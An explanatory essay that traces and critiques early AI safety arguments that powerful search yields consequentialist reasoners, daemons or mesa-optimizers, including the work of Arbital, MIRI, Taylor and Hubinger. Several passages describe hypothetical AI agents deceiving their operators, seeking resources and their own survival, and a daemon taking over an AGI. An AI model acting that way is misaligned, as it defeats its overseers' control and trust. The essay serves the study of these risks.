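# Early arguments that powerful search produces consequentialist reasoners

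## Search, selection and consequentialist reasoning

Most AI developers don't write out a system's behaviour rule by rule. They set a task, score success at it, and let an automatic search adjust a program until it scores well. The developers choose the score but not how the resulting program works inside. Before 2019, a small group of writers on AI safety tried to predict those inner workings. They argued that a strong enough search, with enough freedom in what it may build, tends to produce a program that reasons about the consequences of its actions.

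Many of these early arguments came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI worked for years on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The rest came largely from Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Many of the texts were on Arbital, a site intended to succeed Wikipedia that closed in 2017. The forum LessWrong has since taken over Arbital's pages, as its team explains in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025).

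### Search and its strength

In this argument, a search is any process that tries candidate programs or policies and keeps those that score well. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a thermostat's policy might be "If the room is below 18 degrees, switch on the heater." A rat that has learned a maze, an example from Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, also follows a policy when it repeats the turns that led to food last time.

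Natural selection is a search in this sense: mutation supplies the candidates and reproduction scores them. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, fits the definition less neatly because it works on one network at a time rather than a pool of candidates, which may well affect what it finds. At each step, it calculates which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would lower the error, then makes all those changes at once. It still counts as search because each step replaces the current candidate with a neighbour that should score better.

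*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection, which picks among explicitly given possibilities, from control, as when a heat-seeking missile steers by feedback from its sensors. Demski's most basic case of selection is a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects the rest. A filter can achieve little because it makes only one pass, while natural selection achieves far more by repeating the process.

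The result of a search also depends on which candidates are available. If the candidates differ only in the temperature at which a thermostat switches on, the search will return a thermostat however long it runs. A general program space is a set of candidates rich enough to include any computation, or nearly any, such as the set of programs that can be written in an ordinary programming language. These languages are Turing-complete, meaning that, given enough time and memory, they can express anything a computer can compute. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* gives three-layer neural networks with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons as an example of a space that is too limited. Such a network passes its input through a few fixed steps and stops. The page suggests, without proof, that probably no amount of training would turn one into an optimizer in its own right.

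Optimization pressure is how strongly a search selects. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to put a number on it. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Count those at least as good as the outcome that the process actually reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Then take the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal, which gives the answer in bits. If there are N possible outcomes and k of them are at least as good as the one achieved,

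bits = log₂(N / k).

An optimizer that gets the second-best of eight outcomes (N = 8, k = 2) has log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of power. One with 20 bits can hit a target that contains about one in a million of the possible outcomes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each further bit halves the size of the target it can hit.

An outcome can score highly on this measure by being improbable, even if it is not the best possible. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a vehicle, so a random arrangement is very unlikely to produce even an unremarkable car. The Corolla is therefore highly optimized, although better cars are possible. Similarly, a search over programs can be strong without finding the best one.

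Keeping the best of a thousand random programs exerts about 10 bits of selection pressure, and keeping the best of a million exerts about 20. Reaching 100 bits this way would take around 10³⁰ draws, which is infeasible in practice. A search that reaches 100 bits therefore has to build each round on the survivors of the previous one.

The number depends on which baseline counts as "random". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by defining the measure relative to a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody were optimizing. One commenter objected that finding the right default is most of the difficulty, since a taco is much easier to come by in Berkeley than in a desert. The same problem arises for programs, because a random string of characters is a very different baseline from a random short program that runs. The measure also uses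 only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

Measuring optimization in bits also leaves out the effort a search takes. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that, without accounting for effort, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky suggested dividing by the resources used, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization. He also conceded, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. The measure therefore defines what "a stronger search" means but rarely provides a usable number.

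### Choosing by forecast

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an action because it is expected to lead to a preferred outcome, as a burglar does when planning a burglary. It is distinct from consequentialism in ethics, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

Arbital breaks consequentialist reasoning into parts using an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize paperclips. The prediction that this AI would make itself smarter if it could rests on four assumptions: it can forecast the consequences of improving itself and of not doing so, it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and it outputs the action whose forecast outcome ranks higher. Without any one of these assumptions, the prediction no longer follows. For example, an AI with this goal but no idea what self-improvement would do has no reason to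 attempt it.

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between actions only when the forecasts are certain. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes five outcomes, from A (worst) to E (best), and two gambles: a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the outcomes have evenly spaced values from 0 to 4, both gambles have an average value of 2.4. If E's value is 5 instead of 4, the second gamble's average rises to 3. A reasoner who faces uncertainty therefore needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, so that it can compare averages.

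One way to find an action is backward chaining, in which the reasoner starts from the desired outcome, works out what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, and so on until it reaches something it can do now. Arbital observes that people go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later. A traveller reasoning backward from being in Oxford would see that they can get there by taking a flight, that they have to be at the airport to take it, and that they can get to the airport in a taxi, which they can order now.

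A chess program that looks ahead typically works forward, from the available moves to the positions they could lead to. It counts as a consequentialist reasoner on Arbital's definition because it picks moves by their expected results. However, its competence is narrow, since it can only forecast events on the board. A human player can also foresee that a good move could win the game and then the tournament, and that the prize money could pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket and get milk. Connecting the move to the milk requires some understanding of each domain in between. Arbital treats this cross-domain reasoning as one of the critical aspects of human intelligence.

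Bees build hives and beavers build dams, as Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, but a beaver cannot work out how to build a hive, because its skill at building dams came from evolution and does not carry over to other tasks.

### Results without forecasts

A beaver's dam holds back water, which helps the beaver. Behaviour can fit a future result like this even when nothing predicted that result. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. The behaviour fits the result because selection kept it for producing that result in the past.

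Arbital gives the example of a butterfly, whose DNA comes from a long line of butterflies that reproduced, while DNA that built poor reproducers died out. Under similar conditions, the butterfly's body and habits will lead to reproduction again. Neither the butterfly nor natural selection represents that outcome.

The machine counterpart is a program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more frequent when it has led to reward. Such a program might have no model of what would happen if the paddle moved here or there. It might only be repeating what won last time. (It might also have such a model. A high score is compatible with both.)

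Yudkowsky had drawn much the same contrast in his November 2007 essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*. According to the summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted on LessWrong, DNA learns through consequences that actually occurred, while a brain can imagine consequences.

While the environment stays the same, a Pong player that forecasts is hard to tell from one that merely repeats. If the player is good, an observer can predict either kind by expecting the winning move. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb in *Optimization* is to treat a process as optimizing when it is easier to predict from its goals than from its exact internal state. The rule works for the chess computer Deep Blue, because it is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. But it also works for the butterfly, so passing this test is not evidence of forecasting.

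Natural selection and consequentialist reasoning respond differently when the environment changes. Arbital uses the example of birth control. Human desires evolved when sex regularly led to children. Contraception broke that link, but natural selection did not immediately adjust, and people still carry genes suited to the old conditions. A planner that wanted as many descendants as possible, and knew what the pill does, would have changed its behaviour right away.

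Suppose someone reverses the controls in Pong, so that "up" moves the paddle down. A player that repeats old winning moves starts losing. A player that forecasts can switch as soon as it learns about the reversal, but until then its outdated model will make it lose just as badly. More training would fit the repeating player to the new controls too, but it would need a run of games under the new rules, while the forecaster may need only one fact. On a larger scale, Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

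Many systems do both. A strong chess player relies on general habits of play that have worked before, and also calculates ahead from the current position. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a later post that gives the contrast new names, uses chess and mathematics as examples of the mixture. It therefore seems better to ask how much of a program's success comes from forecasting, and in which domains, than to sort programs into two categories.

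### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a separate idea that often appears alongside the argument about search. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some means would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand has a reason to stay in working order, because otherwise the counting may stop. The thesis predicts what means an agent will choose once it has goals, but doesn't address whether a search would produce such an agent.

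Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's formulation, that certain means would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those means. The first claim does not establish the second without further argument. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

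## What the claim says and how MIRI stated it

The convergence claim holds that a strong search over a general program space tends to return consequentialist reasoners. Unlike instrumental convergence, it is about how an agent with goals might come to exist. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* makes this claim only near the end, while discussing whether developers could make AI safer by leaving out consequentialist reasoning, for example by building systems that only answer questions or only imitate a person. According to Arbital, this is harder than it looks, partly because the reasoning might arise even if nobody builds it in.

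### Three worries

The broadest worry applies to any strong search. According to Arbital, consequentialist reasoning "may to some extent be a convergent or default outcome" when something is optimized "hard enough". "Convergent" means that searches with different tasks and starting points would end up with the same kind of program. The supporting example is natural selection, which does not forecast outcomes but eventually produced humans, who do.

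"To some extent" allows for searches that return something else, and for programs that reason about consequences only some of the time. The claim doesn't specify how hard is "hard enough", so it is difficult to refute. If a search returns no reasoner, a defender can always reply that it didn't optimize hard enough. A fair test would have to fix the required strength in advance, which is rarely possible with the measure in bits.

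Arbital then applies the argument to the parts of a system. Suppose developers design an AI without a planner but use a search to tune one of its components, such as the one that decides which stored facts to look up. Arbital says we "might similarly worry" that optimizing any internal part hard enough would embed consequentialism somewhere. This argument applies only if the search selects from a space so general that some of the most effective answers embed consequentialist reasoning, which excludes a search over thermostat settings.

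Even with that condition, "some of" is too weak to support the convergence claim. Suppose a search over about a billion programs (2³⁰) applies 20 bits of pressure, which leaves the best 1,024. If ten of those are consequentialist reasoners, then some of the most effective answers do contain such reasoning, but a search that picks one of the 1,024 at random would return a reasoner only about 1% of the time. Searches would *tend* to return reasoners only if reasoners made up most of the top programs or the search somehow favoured them.

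The remaining worry is that a machine may need to be consequentialist in some internal respects to be smart enough for sufficiently useful work. One of Arbital's examples is choosing what to think about. A mathematician with a day to work on a conjecture could try to prove it or look for a counterexample, and will probably pick whichever seems more likely to settle the question. A machine might have to choose its thoughts in the same way. It might also have to redesign its own parts by predicting the effects of changes.

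This worry applies to hand-written programs as much as to the results of a search. It is that nobody may be able to get a sufficiently advanced machine "sufficiently early" without such reasoning, so another design might be possible but take longer to invent.

The worry that search produces reasoners by default can be right even if the worry that useful work requires them is wrong, because equally useful designs might exist that searches rarely find. Useful work might also require a reasoner that no practical search can find, in which case developers who rely on search won't get a useful machine.

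Arbital also calls consequentialism "an extremely basic idiom of optimization". But its examples include the butterfly and the maze-trained rat, which don't need to forecast anything, so these examples give little reason to expect that a search will return a program that makes forecasts.

The chess example on the same page has a similar limit. A weak program might have a habit, such as grabbing the centre of the board, that helps an observer predict its moves. As the program becomes strongly superhuman, Arbital argues, no such habit ever takes priority over making the winning move. A commenter doubted this, imagining that an expert could still tell apart two superhuman programs, one with the daring style of the champion Mikhail Tal and one with the caution of Tigran Petrosian. Even if Arbital is right, the argument describes only the moves and doesn't establish whether the program finds them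 by looking ahead or from a very large stock of learned responses.

Arbital concludes that research on removing consequentialism isn't automatically doomed, but that removing it is a deeper and stranger problem than building an AI "with all the consequentialist aspects taken out".

### Optimization daemons

A companion page, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, calls the optimizer that such a search produces a "daemon". The term covers a system that heavy optimization pressure has turned into an optimizer, especially one that is powerful or has different goals from the process that made it. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection.

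In Arbital's imagined machine case, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. A daemon then emerges from that system and takes over the AGI. The daemon's goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available computer memory. The AGI runs this search on itself, but the reasoning would apply equally to a search that developers run.

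Arbital lists four conditions and wants at least one of them to hold wherever anything applies optimization pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and the developers can know this reliably. When the page appeared, this seemed true of all existing systems, except for the part about knowing.
- The candidate space is too restricted to contain a daemon, however strong the pressure. The example is the three-layer network without loops.
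- The AI understands optimization well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. A rule against one type of daemon may not suffice, because the search may find a similar type that the rule doesn't cover.
- The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. If it has a shutdown button, for example, the same button must stop them too.

Only weak optimization pressure or a restricted search space would explain why a search didn't produce a reasoner. An AI that deliberately avoids daemons must already understand the danger, and shared goals would make a reasoner safe but wouldn't stop one from arising. Arbital doesn't prove that either condition would prevent a reasoner in a given case, or give a method for finding how much pressure is too much.

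The list also doesn't imply that a daemon will appear whenever all four conditions fail. Arbital's wording is that heavy pressure "can" turn a system into an optimizer. That possibility is reason for concern to a designer who wants a guarantee. The convergence claim needs more support than the safety advice because it is a forecast, which depends on how often such optimizers appear.

### The idea before Arbital

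Part of the idea is much older than Arbital. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai wrote to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technologies, to ask why people are not "faithful servants of our genes". His message, later republished in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, describes two safeguards that had kept people spreading their genes: built-in desires, which birth control made easy to bypass, and beliefs learned in childhood that justified having children, such as belief in a God who wants humans to be fertile. Dai thought that after the invention of printing, ideas began to spread too fast for these safeguards. He feared that a superintelligent machine would get around whatever its makers built in just as easily.

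Dai wrote about why a reasoner might stop serving the process that made it. He took the existence of brains for granted and didn't argue that a strong search tends to produce them. His message is therefore more a precursor to the worry about wrong goals than to the convergence claim. He says that it went mostly unnoticed and that MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016.

That date is uncertain. LessWrong's old wiki also places the daemon page "probably in 2016", but a later MIRI paper credits Yudkowsky with noting the problem in 2015.

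### MIRI and Christiano on "messy" AI

By early 2017, MIRI's researchers and Christiano were following different research plans. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions two posts by Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI. The first discusses the reasons for this difference, and the follow-up covers the motivations for MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", which aimed at a complete theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Taylor used "the MIRI view" as shorthand for the combined views of Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, since people at MIRI didn't all agree.

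Taylor uses "messy" for AI produced by a process like gradient descent or brute-force search. "Principled" AI would rest on a theory comparable to probability theory, so that its designers could understand why it acts as it does. The two sides disagreed about which kind to work on, but according to Taylor, both accepted that brute-force search would find minds with values far from human ones, and that highly advanced agents would by default gather resources and deceive their operators.

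MIRI's view was that people who are confused about intelligence tend to hide the confusion inside a component they don't understand, such as a trained network. Researchers who worked out the principles of good reasoning could instead build a system whose reasoning they recognized. The system could still include messy components if their abilities were tightly limited.

Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. The success of deep learning suggested that learning is usually the best way for machines to acquire good rules of reasoning. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and couldn't expect to outdo everyone else at building capable AI. He therefore wanted to take whatever methods worked and find either a way to make an equally capable version that pursued human values or a clear reason why nobody could.

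Taylor reports that Christiano also mostly agreed with MIRI that simple rules of reasoning can carry over to problems without quick feedback, as when scientists make predictions about distant galaxies. He mostly agreed, too, that a brute-force search might plausibly find agents that use such rules by testing them on small tasks, and that the result might not be aligned. Christiano's own argument about prediction was one of the examples. The dispute was therefore mainly over how to respond to the danger, and it is weak evidence about whether the convergence claim is true.

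Taylor's follow-up made the claim part of a longer argument. She distinguished reasoning that designers understand from reasoning that arises inside part of a system without their understanding it. One of her examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It looks ahead through possible moves by a method its programmers chose, but its trained network may also make predictions that nobody programmed. Another example was a system that breeds video-game policies by combining those that score well. She thought that, given enough computation, the policies' own reasoning about consequences would probably come to dominate the system.

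The longer argument is that the first AI systems able to change the world's course decisively will be good at consequentialist reasoning, and that if development continues as usual, this reasoning will arise in parts that the designers don't understand. It would probably come with a more or less random goal, so the systems would act against human interests. "Good" reasoning here includes predicting the behaviour of systems that contain people and carrying out plans that take months or years, which goes well beyond looking ahead in chess.

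Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor prompted the piece, was most sceptical of the opening step. He expected the first such systems to reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does with Go. Taylor also had some doubts about that step. Soares found it fairly plausible that a highly capable system must contain some simple core of good reasoning, but he wasn't very confident, and his argument didn't depend on it. He was more worried that developers could build powerful AI without understanding that core, which would make the system much harder to align.

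Outsiders had trouble understanding the reasoning. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, the head of technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reported that it had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for the research. Most of them neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff. The writer relied instead on the simpler case that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. This case doesn't depend on what searches tend to find. MIRI's research could therefore be worthwhile even if the convergence claim is false, and its researchers' commitment to that work doesn't show how strongly they believed the claim.

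### Doubts and later wording

Taylor also questioned whether an ideal agent would need a daemon at all. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, published on 11 February 2017, she imagined an agent that wants a rocket to reach Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might design a rocket that works but also carries robots to serve their own purposes. Asking them makes sense only if they know something the agent doesn't.

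Her toy model replaces the rocket with a string of characters. The string "works" if a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, turns it into an output that starts with 100 zeros. If these are binary digits, finding such a string by trial and error takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or roughly 10³⁰, but checking one takes a moment. The simulated aliens know strings that work, and they offer a treacherous one. The agent accepts it because it would rather have a treacherous string that works than no working string. If the agent could see everything the aliens know, it could ignore their advice and pick a harmless string itself.

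An ideal agent that runs the simulation should, in principle, be able to learn whatever the simulated aliens know, and would then have no reason to rely on them. Real searches can rarely do this. Gradient descent adjusts a network without identifying what the network has learned, so it can't extract the knowledge without keeping the reasoner too.

Twelve days later, Taylor partly revised her view in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. She now thought the argument about ideal agents probably held in some cases but not in general. An agent can divide its goal among subagents, which divide their shares further, and at each division a subagent could end up with the wrong goal. A maximally efficient agent would therefore have daemons and spend some of its resources controlling them, much as a whale's body must control cancer.

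One commenter thought a well-built mind probably wouldn't develop sophisticated daemons, and pointed out that the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. The visual system is a fair example of a heavily optimized part that stays in its role, but its job is fairly narrow, so it may not tell us much about searches over many different tasks.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) restated the idea for MIRI in newer vocabulary. Demski and Garrabrant observe that writing a program that finds a good machine translation system is easier than writing the system directly. They argue that if the problem is rich enough and the search impressive enough, the solutions "might themselves be intelligently optimizing something". Such an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), a term that largely replaced "daemon".

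Their definition of an optimizer covers any algorithm that does significant computational work to find something that scores highly, so it is broader than consequentialist reasoning. A subroutine that looks for the shortest way to encode a file would count, even if it makes no predictions about the world. Finding a search process inside a trained network would therefore not by itself confirm the convergence claim. Demski and Garrabrant do expect powerful mesa-optimizers to have an incentive to become agents, but that doesn't follow from the definition alone.

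### The argument in five premises

None of these texts sets the argument out premise by premise. To get from a strong search to the kind of reasoner that worried MIRI, it needs at least the following:

1. The space contains consequentialist reasoners.
2. The search can reach them.
3. They outscore rival programs across the tasks.
4. No other pressure, such as a preference for small or fast programs, favours an equally good rival.
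5. A reasoner found in this way pursues outcomes generally, not only inside one task.

Premise 1 is easy to satisfy with an ordinary programming language and unlimited memory, if a computer can do consequentialist reasoning at all. It is less obviously true for a network of fixed size that must answer in a fixed number of steps. The premise fails in Arbital's restricted space.

Premise 2 matters because a program can exist in the space without the search finding it. Suppose a planner needs both a model of the world and a procedure that uses the model to choose actions. If neither part raises the score alone, a search that moves by small improvements won't favor programs that have only one of them. The argument therefore needs either a path on which the intermediate programs also score well or a search that can make large jumps. Weak pressure is also a problem, since the search may stop before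 it reaches the planner.

Arbital's phrase "some of the most effective answers" is too weak for premise 3, which requires reasoners to do better than the alternatives on the tasks that the search scores. If the only task is always the same maze, a program that has memorized the turns can tie with one that plans a route.

Premise 4 matters when two programs tie, and it can fail for one kind of search and hold for another. Computing a plan takes longer than recalling a memorized turn, so a search that penalizes slow programs would keep the memorizer. A search that penalizes long programs might keep the planner instead, if it is shorter than the list of turns.

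The first four premises are enough for the literal convergence claim, because even a chess program that looks ahead counts as a consequentialist reasoner. But nobody at MIRI was worried about a program whose reasoning covers only the chessboard. The argument needs premise 5 to reach the reasoning Taylor describes, which covers people, institutions and plans over months. Cotton-Barratt's doubt about narrow domains applies most directly to this premise.

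The premises form a chain, so moderate confidence in each leaves limited confidence in the whole. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about 33%. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

The word "convergent" also appears in instrumental convergence. The two claims fit together, since one is that a search will return a reasoner and the other is that the reasoner will want resources. But either could be true without the other. Searches might return reasoners whose goals are so limited that gathering resources never helps, or they might return no reasoners, while any that people built by hand would still want resources. Arbital adds the complication that reasoning about convergent strategies generally requires "at least pseudoconsequentialism". A program could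 thus have acquired a habit of gathering resources because the habit scored well, without forecasting what the resources would be for.

Coherence arguments concern how an agent's choices fit together. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to something they prefer. After three swaps with a trader, they have the drink they started with and three fewer pennies. These arguments are meant to show that an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it maximized expected utility. They don't establish how the agent arrives at its choices. A long enough table of stored responses could make the same choices as a planner and avoid the same losses. Arbital mentions coherence only as a parallel, suggesting that consequentialism might be hard to avoid in the way that expected utility is hard to avoid for certain choices.

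The claim that a reasoner's goals will be wrong is also separate, although Dai, Arbital and Taylor all discuss it alongside the search. Arbital's condition about subagents that share the original agent's goals describes a case where a search produces reasoners and nothing goes wrong. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to expect the goals to differ. Repeating exactly the same search would be pointless, so a mesa-optimizer must simplify the original problem, and its goal will tend to be an easier stand-in. If the outer search's goal is pizza, the inner one's may be kneading dough. This argument assumes that the inner optimizer exists, which the five premises are meant to establish.

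## Why varied tasks might favour a planner

Premise 3 is that consequentialist reasoners outscore rival programs across the tasks. The usual argument for it compares what each kind of program has to store. A search must fit fixed rules case by case, since the right turns for one maze are useless in the next. A planner stores a model of what its actions do, a goal, and a procedure for using the two to work out what to do in each case. Covering another task takes more rules in a rule-based program but only another goal in a planner, so the planner needs less description per task as the number of tasks grows. It can also cope with cases that the search never tested.

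Engineers rely on the same contrast. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an agent that learns a policy from reward must relearn it from scratch when the task changes, while one that has learned a predictive model can keep the model and change the goal.

The argument also predates MIRI's worry. In 1987, Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes as functions from states to actions. A system with a universal plan looks up the next action for its current state instead of working out a sequence of steps. In 1989, Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that such a lookup table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. For example, 20 yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in about a million ways (2²⁰), and 30 facts in about a billion. Schoppers defended the approach, and the two were still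 arguing about it years later.

### A grid with walls

As an illustration, take a grid of 20 by 20 cells with walls between some neighbouring cells, but with a route from every cell to every other. For one goal cell, a table of moves gives the next step on a shortest route from each of the other 399 cells. There are four possible moves, so each entry takes 2 bits and the table takes 798 bits. A planner instead receives the map and the goal as input and works out the route. Assume that the planner takes 4,000 bits.

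| Goals to cover | Tables of moves | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 798 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 5 | 3,990 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 6 | 4,788 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 400 | 319,200 bits | 4,000 bits |

The tables are shorter than the planner for up to five goals and longer for six or more. If the planner took 8,000 bits, the tables would stay shorter for up to ten goals. Whatever size we assume for the planner, the tables eventually become longer, because each new goal adds 798 bits to them and nothing to the planner.

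The planner's size so far leaves out the map. Storing the map would take at most 760 bits, one for each place where a wall could stand between two neighbouring cells. That brings the planner to 4,760 bits, still slightly less than six tables. If someone moves the walls, many of the table entries will be wrong, while the planner needs only the new map.

The planner pays for this in running time. The table needs one lookup per move, but the planner may have to examine up to 400 cells before it can choose. (How penalties on size and running time affect the result is a matter for premise 4.)

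However, a shorter program doesn't necessarily score higher. The tables give moves just as good as the planner's on any goal they cover. The planner outscores them only if the tests include goals or maps that the tables don't cover, or if there isn't room for all the tables. In 10,000 bits, for instance, the tables could cover only 12 of the 400 goals, while the planner could cover them all.

### The same grid without walls

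Without the walls, a very short rule for reducing the distance to the goal is enough. For example, the rule is to move east if the goal is in a column further east, and north if it is in the same column but further north. This rule handles all 400 goals, including any that the search never tested, and it would work on a grid of a million cells. It compares the current position with the goal's and picks a step, without predicting where the step will lead.

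Generalizing therefore doesn't always require planning. The argument depends on the assumption that a search has to fit fixed rules case by case, which is false when a short rule can capture a regularity the cases share. Ginsberg's point about the size of tables has the same limit. Most possible tables have no short description, but the tasks people set are not a random sample of them.

With walls, a walker following the rule can get stuck in a dead end. But simple rules also work in some mazes. If a maze has no loops, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually pass through every cell, and so will reach any goal without planning, though the route may be very long. A search that scores only arrival would score this walker the same as a planner, while one that counts steps would score the planner higher. So whether premise 3 holds depends on how the search scores candidates, as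 well as on how varied the tasks are.

### The argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the argument its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the outer search the "base optimizer". They count a program as a mesa-optimizer only if it itself searches for outputs, plans or policies that score well on an objective represented inside it, so producing useful results is not enough.

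Hubinger and colleagues base their argument about generalization on the idea that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits. The base optimizer can do this work in advance by tuning the program's responses, or the program can do it while running by searching for a good action. For many systems of the time, training used far more computation than running the finished program. They thought this generally favoured doing the work in advance, which produces a network of well-tuned rules of thumb.

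They expected the balance to shift in varied environments, and sketched a toy model to explain why. Suppose that an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend. Building a program that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) of them, and the rest goes into tuning. The tuning has to spread over all N instances, but the program can apply its own x bits to whichever instance it meets. Each instance therefore receives

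(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 bits and each bit of optimization at run time takes 10 bits to build. With 5 instances, putting all of P into tuning gives each instance 200 bits, while putting it all into search gives each one 100. With 100 instances, tuning gives each one only 10 bits, while search still gives each one 100. The two are equal at 10 instances.

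The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. In the open grid, one rule serves all 400 goals, so they count as one instance in the model, and tuning is easily the better option. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because it depends on how finely one divides the environment, and that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

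When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the text on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter objected to one of these assumptions. The model assumes that a searcher is equally hard to build for any environment, because search is a general method. The commenter thought this plainly false, because an efficient searcher needs built-in knowledge of its environment. Many problems are very hard in general but easy when they have a particular structure, and a searcher has to exploit that structure. The reply was that the difficulty does vary, but only has to be roughly constant for the model to work. The commenter still had the opposite intuition. If the commenter is right, a searcher for a very varied environment might be so hard to build that its advantage in the toy model shrinks or disappears.

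Like Arbital, Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with biological evolution. Evolution has to tune a plant's responses directly and spread that work over a huge range of conditions, so the responses stay simple. An animal with a nervous system can do some of the optimization itself, using what it currently senses. Hubinger and colleagues offered this only as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that one optimizer can produce another.

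A second part of the argument is that training tends to favour simple programs, and a planner can be a compressed version of a very complicated policy because it works out the right moves instead of storing them. Go, chess and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one strategy, looking ahead with the help of rules of thumb, works for all of them. A program that learns to classify random noise can't be compressed in this way because noise has no pattern.

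Compression could favour a planner even when there is only one task. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single maze so long and complicated that a list of its turns takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. With the sizes assumed above, a table of moves for one goal becomes longer than the planner only when the grid reaches 45 by 45 cells, at which point the table takes 4,048 bits.

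Hubinger repeated both arguments in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. He expected training to produce models that search because search "generalizes really well" and is "a relatively simple procedure". Like the two kinds of Pong player, a model that searches and a model with many rules of thumb may look identical in training. Hubinger thought that which one emerged would depend on the training process's other biases, such as a preference for simplicity.

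*Risks from Learned Optimization* also lists considerations against learned search. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are too easy to need it because simple rules are enough to play perfectly. Developers could keep tasks narrow by building many specialized services instead of one general system. They could also write the search procedure themselves and use training only to learn the objective, which would leave less for a learned search to add. A planner may also be hard to reach by small steps, which is the difficulty with premise 2.

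The network's design also affects whether a model becomes a mesa-optimizer. A model that learns a separate output for every input can never become one, however varied its tasks are. The ability to store intermediate results gives a model more time to compute, and so more room for search. Tasks that involve people might also encourage search, because a program that can reason about how humans plan may be able to reuse that machinery for its own planning.

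All of this is theory. Hubinger and colleagues chose not to give experimental examples, partly because they expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced systems and partly because nobody could reliably tell whether a given network was an optimizer. (Later researchers did look for planning inside trained networks.)

### When looking ahead helps

The commenter who doubted the toy model also doubted that search generalizes as well as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. Search generalizes only if the program can correctly identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. In the walled grid, a planner whose map omits a wall may keep trying to walk through that wall. A learned planner has to learn its map, so it can fail on new cases because its training didn't cover them, just as a table can.

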